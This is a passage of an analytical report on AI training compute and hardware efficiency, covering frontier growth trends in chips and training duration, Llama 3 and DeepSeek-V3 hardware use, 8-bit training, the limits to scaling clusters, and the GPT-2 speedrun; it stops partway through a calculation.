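This is better evidence than multiplying guesses together, because somebody actually trained the model. But it reflects not only pre-training but also OpenAI's training of gpt-oss-20b to reason at length before answering. The retraining estimate doesn't include this step, which can raise scores a great deal for little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 48%, and the reasoning training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

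A small model can also appear more efficient than it was if a larger model wrote or selected some of its training text, because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the original training compute. Epoch AI also notes that such savings help a developer catch up with an existing model but not surpass it. The forecaster had ruled them out for this reason.

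The model's shape has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. At GPT-3's compute, the rule of 6ND implies about 14.5 trillion training tokens, or 4,000 for every active parameter. If gpt-oss-20b were an ordinary dense model with 3.6 billion parameters, the refitted scaling law suggests that a balanced run could reach the same loss with about a ninth of the compute. This is only a rough estimate, because the law was not meant for such an extreme ratio or for mixtures of experts. Still, OpenAI could probably have made a considerably better model with the same compute if it had not cared about running costs.

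In the same model card, OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b, so a little over 210,000. GPT-3's run was equivalent to 449,000 H100-hours. OpenAI therefore needed slightly less than half the hardware to train gpt-oss-20b with about the same compute, which implies a utilization of around 40%.

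## Growth in chip numbers, chip speed and training time at the frontier

The combined contribution of chip numbers, chip performance and training time was 40 times larger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, and half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, came from running the chips for longer. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI measured the same three factors across 63 large models released since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip performance by 1.41. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year, doubling about every six months.

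### Measuring the three trends

Epoch AI started from its database of notable models and dropped those fine-tuned from an existing model, because they give little information about the scale of pre-training. It kept each remaining model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time.

Estimating chip performance required the most judgement. When a developer had stated the number format, Epoch AI used the chip's peak performance in that format. Otherwise, it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's specialized matrix units, or a slower format if the chip had no such units. It also excluded two models that used more than one type of chip from the fits of chip numbers and chip performance.

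Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor against time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the factor multiplies by the same amount every year. To see how much the slopes depended on particular models, Epoch AI refitted the lines to 500 bootstrap samples. It drew each sample at random from its list of models, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all.

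| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size (n) | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 16 months |
| Training duration (t) | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 20 months |
| Chip performance (p) | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 24 months |
| All three, multiplied for each model (H) | 4.27 | 3.58–4.93 | 5.7 months |
| Training compute (C) | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | 5.8 months |

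The ranges for cluster size and duration overlap a good deal, so the data don't firmly establish which of the two grew faster.

### From growth rates to shares

Each factor's share of the growth again comes from its logarithm. The natural logarithms of 1.69, 1.53 and 1.41 are 0.525, 0.425 and 0.344, and they sum to 1.294. Dividing each by the sum gives cluster size 41% of the growth, duration 33% and chip performance 27%. (Rounding takes the total to 101%.)

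The growth rates of chip numbers, chip speed and training time multiply to only 3.65, while compute grew 4.17 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data rather than better utilization. Some developers report their chips but not their training time, or the reverse, so each growth rate was fitted to a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI took only the models for which it knew all three factors, multiplied the factors for each model and fitted one line to the results, it got growth of 4.27 times a year. This is slightly more than the growth in compute, but the difference was not significant in the bootstrap.

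The shares are therefore accurate only to within several percentage points. For example, if the whole gap came from training duration, duration would account for 39% of the growth and cluster size for 37%.

### Utilization and other checks

Only 22 of the models had utilization estimates. Among these, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% interval: 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for 7% of the growth in compute. Epoch AI left utilization out of the main analysis because the sample was small, the data were poor and the effect was slight.

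That was reasonable, but the weak trend matters here because utilization is the only factor the two groupings place differently. Growth of 1.1 times a year compounds to a factor of 1.46 over four years. The estimate for retraining GPT-3 had a factor of 2.5 over the same period, or 1.26 times a year. The larger gain makes sense because GPT-3 started from unusually low utilization. For the frontier as a whole, counting in hardware rather than compute probably makes less difference than GPT-3's history suggests.

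Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with the top five and top fifteen models instead of the top ten. The results did not change significantly, although cluster size accounted for a larger share of the growth among the top five (48%, against 40% in the matching bootstrap for the top ten). Starting in 2017 or 2019 also made little difference, except that chip performance grew by a factor of 1.6 a year in the series from 2017.

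The likely reason is the switch to smaller number formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 1.35 times a year. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units made the same chip about eight times faster on average. A series that starts earlier includes more of that switch. Chip performance also rises in steps, one for each generation, so a smooth curve is an approximation. Epoch AI fitted a stepped curve as a check and got much the same yearly growth.

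### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Training duration has the clearest limit of the three factors. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. It can start training now, or wait and train for less time with better methods and better chips bought for the same money. A run that takes too long will produce a worse model than one that starts later and finishes on the same day.

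Let T be the deadline and s the starting date, and let the effective compute that a dollar buys per year of training grow as e^(gs). Then the run achieves

E ∝ e^(gs) · (T − s).

Delaying the start by a day raises the first term by a proportion g and lowers the second by a proportion 1/(T − s). The best start is where the two cancel, so the best duration is

T − s = 1/g.

The longest worthwhile training run depends only on the rate of progress, not on the budget or the size of the cluster. Epoch AI's current calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the longest worthwhile run is 1/g ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. With hardware progress alone, the limit would be 3.3 years, so it is short mainly because algorithms improve quickly. Algorithmic progress is hard to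 measure, which makes Epoch AI's interval for the limit wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months. With the retraining estimate's rate for algorithms and data, a factor of 3.6 a year, the limit would be 7.6 months.

The table shows four ways to meet a deadline 18 months away under Epoch AI's rates. The last column gives effective compute in years of training with today's chips and methods.

| Wait before starting | Training duration | Effective compute |
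|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 1.50 |
| 9.4 months | 8.6 months | 2.14 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2.03 |
| 15 months | 3 months | 1.44 |

The optimum is quite flat. An 8.6-month run takes 43% longer than a six-month run and achieves only 6% more. A developer therefore has little reason to train for the full 8.6 months, and setbacks such as hardware failures could easily outweigh the gain.

The model leaves out growing budgets and rented chips. A developer whose budget is growing has a further reason to wait, which would shorten the best run. Epoch AI now gives this little weight because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run already under way. A developer that rents a small part of a large cloud can take more chips for a shorter time, close to the deadline.

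Training duration for the five largest language models at any time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, slightly slower than in the longer series. Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend continued, a leading model published at the end of 2026 would have trained for roughly seven and a half months. That is well above the two to four months that Erben and colleagues described as usual in 2025, so training duration may already have levelled off.

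When training runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless something else speeds up. Without the yearly 1.53-fold growth in duration, the earlier compute growth of 4.17-fold a year falls to 2.7-fold. To make up the difference with chips alone, developers would have to increase the number of chips in their clusters about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

### Faster chips and more of them

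Chip performance depends on the chip industry, and AI developers can do little to speed up its improvement in the short run. Part of its past growth came from switching to lower-precision number formats, and a developer can make each switch only once. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but there are few bits left to remove, and training often needs more precision than running a finished model. Epoch AI counts these gains as chip performance rather than hardware efficiency because it measures efficiency against the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. Memory capacity and bandwidth have improved more slowly, doubling about every four years, which makes the extra arithmetic speed harder to use.

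Cluster size has no comparable technical ceiling, although very large clusters are harder to use fully. It depends on money, electricity and the supply of chips, all of which have grown fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is growth of 2.5 times a year. Multiplying Epoch AI's growth rates for chip numbers and chip performance gives a similar figure of 2.4 times a year.

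Construction has since accelerated. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000. The estimate rests on only ten data points, and varying them by plausible errors gave annual growth factors from 2.3 to 5.1.

The largest site in late 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and projects 1.82 million for early 2027. It puts the power for the site's computers at 946 megawatts and the capital cost at $35.8 billion. The company's disclosures add up to at least 440,000 chips, so each has on average the capacity of about 2.5 H100s. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s about four years earlier. Colossus 2 has about 18 times as many chips,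 each eight times as fast, which gives it 141 times the capacity. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for 58% of that increase and their speed for 42%, close to the 60% and 40% in the trends since 2018.

Comparing Colossus 2 with GPT-4's training cluster gives only an upper bound on the number of chips one training run at Colossus 2 could use, because the Colossus 2 count covers the whole site. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site, and Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

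Power limits growth in capacity more than the capacity figures suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months. The remaining growth in capacity, a factor of about 1.4 a year, has to come from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest sites. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A developer can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years, or roughly four times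 a year, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's total grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If both rates continued, OpenAI would need every AI chip in the world in under five years.

### Whether the trend held in 2026

Recent estimates are, if anything, higher than 4.17. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 5. Individual models fit reasonably well. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or 3.9 times a year.

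Grok 4 is still the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. It was barely larger than its predecessor, Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There is little evidence for 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough compute estimate, and that estimates for other models can be off by a factor of 30. With growth of 5 times a year, a factor of 30 is about two years of growth.

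When developers publish too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute it knows, then uses that fit to estimate compute for the others. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is risky for a study of efficiency because a model with better algorithms looks like one with more compute. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they spend on each answer. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

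Developers built enough hardware to continue the trend. Growth of 3.3 times a year in the capacity of the largest sites and 1.4 times a year in training duration would give growth of 4.6 times a year in compute, which is within Epoch AI's interval. A run with five times the compute of Grok 4's would have taken about 66 days on all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilization. This does not show that anyone did such a run, and nobody outside the companies can say whether training runs followed the trend.

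Extrapolations to 2030 look less certain for the same reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that another five years at the same pace would give training runs roughly 3,000 times as much compute. If training duration stopped growing and the largest sites kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the increase would be about 390-fold, roughly an eighth as much.

### Compute outside the final run

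All these figures describe the final run, which produces the released model. Before it, a developer tests methods at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated what share of R&D compute spending went to final runs at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public.

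| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated each model's training FLOP, divided it by the useful FLOP a chip does in an hour, and multiplied the result by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They also guessed the utilization. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large for final runs to be the main expense.

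These figures are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilization of its other research, they would account for about 17% of the research FLOP.

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu draw no conclusion from only three companies.

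Because final runs use a small share of a company's compute, their compute can grow for years at a different rate from the company's total. OpenAI could in principle have made its 2024 final runs about ten times larger without buying more chips, by giving up its experiments. It would then have lost the gains in algorithmic efficiency and data quality that those experiments produced. Growth rates for final runs don't count the hardware used to produce those gains.

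Grok 4 may illustrate the trade-off. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had found through experiments.

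## Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3: hardware use in two documented training runs

In 2024 Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each published enough about a large training run for outsiders to apply both groupings to it. DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of both the hardware and the compute used for Llama 3 405B, and before post-training it scored about as well on standard tests. Comparing the runs by hardware or by compute therefore gives the same result in this case, a roughly elevenfold difference attributed to algorithms and data.

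### The published figures

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's model card, which Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800-hours.

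| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size (n) | 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s | 8.0 |
| Chip performance (p), 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.0 |
| Training duration (t) | 78 days | 54 days | 1.4 |
| Hardware (H) | 30.84 million hours | 2.66 million hours | 11.6 |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
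| Compute (C), from 6ND | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5 |
| Hardware efficiency (u) | 34.5% | 34.6% | 1.0 |

The durations are the chip-hours divided by the number of chips. Meta ran part of the training on only 8,192 chips, so its run must have lasted somewhat longer than 78 days.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), it differs in its 64-bit performance, which hardly matters for training, and in the speed of the links between chips in the same server, which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. An H800-hour therefore counts as a full equivalent GPU-hour. The slower links make the chip harder to use well, but any resulting loss lowers u and does not change p.

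The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 counts only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does the same for mixtures of experts. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times what DeepSeek's chips could have done during the training run at their peak 16-bit speed.

### How firm the two ratios are

Meta reports an MFU of 38–43%, higher than the table's 34.5%, but its figure describes the cluster while it was running normally. Meta also reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The main stage on 16,384 chips ran at 400 TFLOP/s per chip, so 90% useful time would give an average of 360 TFLOP/s, compared with 341 TFLOP/s for the table's figure. The remaining 5% difference may be fine-tuning, since the model card describes its hours as the total GPU time for training the model. DeepSeek's total, including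 post-training and the extension to longer passages, is 2.788 million GPU hours, which gives a hardware ratio of 11.1.

The compute ratio depends slightly on how one counts attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion FLOP per token and Llama 3 at 2,448 billion for passages of 4,096 tokens, which gives a compute ratio of 10.3 and raises DeepSeek's utilization to 39%, against 35% for Meta. But Meta mostly trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, and Nvidia counts about 2,650 billion FLOP per token at that length, which brings the ratio back up to 11.2. The groupings therefore agree to within about 12%, and the near-perfect match in the table is partly coincidence.

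The equal utilization is also a coincidence. Meta used 16-bit arithmetic on a cluster eight times as large as DeepSeek's, and lost time to failures and coordination. DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic and trained a type of model that needs far more communication between GPUs.

### What the elevenfold factor contains

If the two models are equally good, they have the same effective compute, and DeepSeek's combined factor for algorithms and data (a · d) must be 11.5 times Meta's. DeepSeek tested both base models with its own evaluation software.

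| Test | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of varied text (the Pile), bits per byte, lower is better | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
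| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 72.5 | 90.1 |

On programming, mathematics and Chinese, 11.5 is too low an estimate of DeepSeek-V3's advantage in algorithms and data, because it did better than Llama 3 with less compute. On the Pile, where Llama 3 did better by 0.006 bits per byte, 11.5 is too high, and by more than the scores suggest. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, so that gap is about 0.016 in loss per token. The refitted Chinchilla formula puts Llama 3 only 0.075 above the loss that no training could remove, and a run with a third of its compute would end up about 0.016 worse. On this estimate, DeepSeek's advantage is nearer fourfold than elevenfold. The calculation is rough, since it applies the formula to different text and to runs far larger than those it was fitted to, but it shows that a difference in the third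 decimal place can change the estimate substantially.

One of DeepSeek's experiments helps explain the mismatch. DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter model with and without an extra objective of predicting the token after next. The extra objective raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7, but only lowered the loss on the Pile from 0.658 to 0.657. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is therefore large when measured by programming tests but almost zero when measured by loss.

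Scores also depend on how a test is run. Mozilla's copy of Meta's model card gives Llama 3 a score of 61.6 on MMLU-Pro, with the model allowed to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek measured 52.8 with its own software. Using Meta's score removes most of DeepSeek-V3's 12-point lead.

Data from other models also weakens the inference. DeepSeek used text from its R1 reasoning models in post-training, and the 5,000 GPU-hours it reports for that stage can hardly include the compute used to develop R1. Comparing base models avoids this problem, but DeepSeek's technical report describes the pre-training text only briefly and doesn't name its sources, so outsiders can't tell how much of it earlier models wrote or selected. Meta also used an earlier model, Llama 2, to judge web pages, then trained small classifiers on those judgements to pick out good text.

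Training on data similar to a benchmark can also raise a model's score without improving the model in general. Meta tried adding training questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at the end of pre-training. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on held-out questions, while its 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the final data.

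Mixture of experts is probably a large part of the elevenfold factor, though neither developer's figures isolate it. Meta chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. It balanced model size and data well by its own scaling law, which recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, almost exactly what it used. The factor therefore reflects the difference between a cautious design and an ambitious one. Treating it as the speed of progress would imply a 350-fold gain in a year, since DeepSeek published five months after Meta.

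At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, its pre-training cost $5.3 million. Meta's GPU-hours would have cost about $62 million at the same price. According to the technical report, DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and experiments.

### Training in 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Its chips' peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so either peak is a defensible value for their performance.

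| Reference peak for DeepSeek-V3 | Chip performance | Hardware | Hardware efficiency | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Using the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit peak for DeepSeek-V3 doubles p and halves u, so compute and effective compute don't change. Llama 3 had 11.6 times DeepSeek-V3's hardware and equal utilization under the 16-bit convention, or 5.8 times the hardware and twice the utilization under the 8-bit convention. Either way, it used 11.5 times the compute.

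This choice affects the hardware grouping, which divides the factors between p and u. Using the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit peak doubles the amount of hardware attributed to DeepSeek. The 16-bit convention seems better for comparing these two developers, because Meta's chips could also do 8-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek had the engineering to train a very large model with it. Epoch AI's convention, which measures each run against the peak for its own format, is suited to checking how busy the chips were. Neither peak fits DeepSeek's run perfectly, since it kept attention and several other sensitive steps in 16 or 32 bits.

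Training with 8-bit numbers took considerable engineering. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so a developer has to rescale the numbers in a calculation to fit that range. If one of them is unusually large, scaling to fit it leaves the rest with hardly any precision. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results inside the network) its own scale, and did the same for each block of 128 by 128 parameters. The chips also add up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a trial with sums of 4,096 products. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's software moved each partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. This extra work is one reason 8-bit training doesn't reach twice the speed of 16-bit training.

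DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models and found that the losses differed by less than 0.25%, which it considered within the normal randomness of training. But by the refitted formula, training Llama 3 with about 30% less compute would have raised its loss by only 0.25%. If 8-bit training raised the loss by that much at full scale, lower algorithmic efficiency would offset part of the gain in speed.

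Manufacturers' peak rates are not wholly reliable either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 TFLOP/s per H100. That is 56% of the official peak, but 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, the most a real matrix multiplication achieves according to an engineering handbook the study cites. Measured against that lower figure, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both reached 43%. *LLMQ* (2025), which covers training on cheaper chips, found that Nvidia's L40S reached only three quarters of its advertised rate on a large multiplication, while a consumer card, the 5060 Ti, reached up to 108%. This alone can make comparisons of utilization between different chips misleading.

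### What holds utilization down

Memory is the most basic constraint. Llama 3's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta had to spread each copy of the model over many chips. Splitting the work makes each piece smaller, which tends to lower utilization. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic only by a factor of four. When the pieces are small enough, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

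Recalculating intermediate results to save memory also lowers utilization. If a developer recalculates all of them, the chips do 8N FLOP per token, of which only 6N count towards MFU. Meta managed memory carefully enough to avoid recalculation for most of the run, and DeepSeek recalculated only a few steps that take little compute.

Chips lose more time to communication. Chips that hold different parts of a model have to pass results to each other, and chips that process different text have to combine their updates after every step. In a mixture of experts, the system also sends each token to whichever chips hold its experts. For DeepSeek-V3 this communication took about as long as the computation itself, so doing one after the other would have halved the speed. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that overlaps the two, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. It also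 changed the model to limit traffic on the slow links between servers, by restricting each token's eight specialized experts to at most four servers.

Algorithmic efficiency and hardware efficiency are hard to separate in DeepSeek-V3's training run. Its mixture-of-experts design reduced the compute needed, but with ordinary software it would also have left much of the hardware's capacity unused.

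Some idle time comes from working in stages. Meta placed successive layers of the model on different chips, as on an assembly line, and the later stages wait at the start of each batch while the earlier ones wait at the end. Meta gives the idle time, relative to the working time, as

(P − 1) / (V · M),

where P is the number of chips in the line, V the number of separate groups of layers on each chip, and M the number of small batches that pass through. Doubling the number of chips while keeping the total batch the same halves M, so the idle time doubles. Meta saw something like this when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips. Each chip's useful rate fell from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s, and Meta blamed the smaller batch for each group of chips.

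Failures also reduced hardware use in Meta's Llama 3 run, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and faulty GPUs caused 148 of them. Because all the chips work in step, a single failure can force the whole job to restart, and one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Midday heat also slowed the chips, and throughput varied by 1–2% over the day. Meta still kept the run doing useful training more than 90% of the time, mostly through quick automatic restarts. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

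### Why more chips mean lower utilization

Communication, idle stages and failures all get worse as a cluster grows, so u depends on n. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured the effect at Meta on up to 2,048 H100s. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters, adding chips while keeping the load assigned to each chip constant. Up to 128 chips, communication overlapped fully with computation. From 128 to 2,048 chips, the useful work per second from each chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did only ten times as much work per second. Power per chip fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

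In this experiment, resources grew sixteenfold and efficiency fell under the hardware grouping. Under the compute grouping, resources grew tenfold and efficiency did not change, so this grouping does not show the efficiency lost in scaling up.

Fernandez and colleagues also kept the total batch fixed and spread it over more chips, as a developer might do to finish sooner. MFU fell from 40% on 16 chips to under 15% on 256. This was a severe test, because the model was small and the batch was only 32 passages. In the experiment with constant work per chip, utilization fell by about 11% each time the cluster doubled, compared with 7% when Meta doubled the cluster for Llama 3. Larger models give each chip more arithmetic to do between messages, and dividing the model carefully recovers some of the loss. But utilization fell in both cases, and Fernandez and colleagues expect faster chips to help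 only slightly unless networks and memory also improve.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes a 2024 model by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph of how far training runs can scale. They estimate that a three-month run can't use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 40 times the estimate for Grok 4, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. At 40% utilization, a run of that size would need about 6.4 million H100s, nearly six times the capacity of Colossus 2.

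A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum time for a message between chips. A model with N parameters and 20N training tokens needs 20N/B steps, where B is the number of tokens in a batch. Every step has to pass through all the layers forwards and backwards, and with two messages per layer each way it takes at least 4 × layers × latency. For the run to finish in time t,

N ≤ t · B / (80 · layers · latency).

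With 9 microseconds of latency, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the largest model that could be trained has about 400 trillion parameters and would take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not raise this limit.

Larger batches would let training runs grow further before utilization falls, since they mean fewer steps and more work to share out in each. But beyond some size, adding more text to a batch improves the model very little. Epoch AI cites a result by Zhang and colleagues in which the useful batch size grows faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. With that result, utilization starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 150 times the earlier limit of 2 × 10²⁸. Both runs here used batches well over 4 million tokens, with Meta reaching 16 million and DeepSeek about 63 million. The earlier limit is therefore probably too low, though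 neither developer showed how much efficiency it lost by using such large batches.

### Whether system-level gains were 2-fold or 20-fold

In the first version of his essay on algorithmic progress, Steven Byrnes suggested that improvements in how software uses the chips had contributed up to a factor of 20. These improvements were lower-precision numbers, better ways of dividing the work, and faster methods of calculating attention. A critic replied that the factor for training was about 2, because the utilization of published runs had hardly changed. It was 30% on a single V100 in 2019 and 39% on 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 in 2025, and the highest figure on the critic's list was 55%.

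Meta's hardware utilization fell as it moved to more and faster chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates 49% utilization for the largest version of the first Llama, which Meta trained on 2,048 A100s. A year later, Meta got around 40% for Llama 3 with eight times as many chips, each about three times as fast.

The critic also pointed out that separate improvements don't multiply. If attention takes a fifth of the training time and becomes three times as fast, the whole run speeds up by only 15%. Many of the improvements apply only to running finished models, so they can make serving much cheaper without affecting the cost of training. Byrnes accepted that utilization had stayed roughly constant and revised the essay.

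For training, the critic is clearly closer to right. GPT-3's utilization was just under 20%, so even perfect use of the chips would give only about a fivefold gain. Switching to 8-bit numbers as well would raise that to about tenfold, measured against the 16-bit peak, so a factor of 20 isn't possible from that starting point.

But a factor of 2 understates the engineers' contribution. Holding utilization at 40% while clusters grow from 2,000 chips to 16,000 takes constant work, and software from 2020 would do much worse on a modern cluster. Better systems software made the larger clusters usable, but most of that benefit appears in the six-factor scheme as growth in cluster size.

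## The GPT-2 speedrun: hardware requirements on a fixed machine

Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100s. Because the machine never changes, the training time directly measures the hardware requirement, whereas for GPT-3 it had to be estimated. The record had fallen from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds by October 2026, when one entry cut it to 6.7 seconds. In the first eight months, almost all of the speedup came from needing less compute, and very little from using the chips better.

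### The contest

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules and lists the records. A run counts if the model's average loss on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, is at most 3.28. That was the loss of Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the model, the optimizer and the software, but not the stream of training text. Since the loss varies a little from run to run, they usually have to submit enough runs to show statistically that the average loss across runs meets the target.

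The starting time of 45 minutes on eight H100s is 6 H100-hours. At 39.9 seconds the requirement is 0.089 H100-hours, and at 6.7 seconds it is 0.015. These times exclude the minutes spent compiling the program before its first run. Compilation time would be negligible in a run lasting months, but here it is longer than the training time.

### Less compute or better use of the chips

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page from February 2025, gives token counts for the original run and for the record at that time, which was 2.997 minutes. The original run needed 10 billion tokens and the record needed 0.73 billion. If each token takes about the same arithmetic in both, the split is:

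Fall in the hardware requirement: 45 / 2.997 = 15.0

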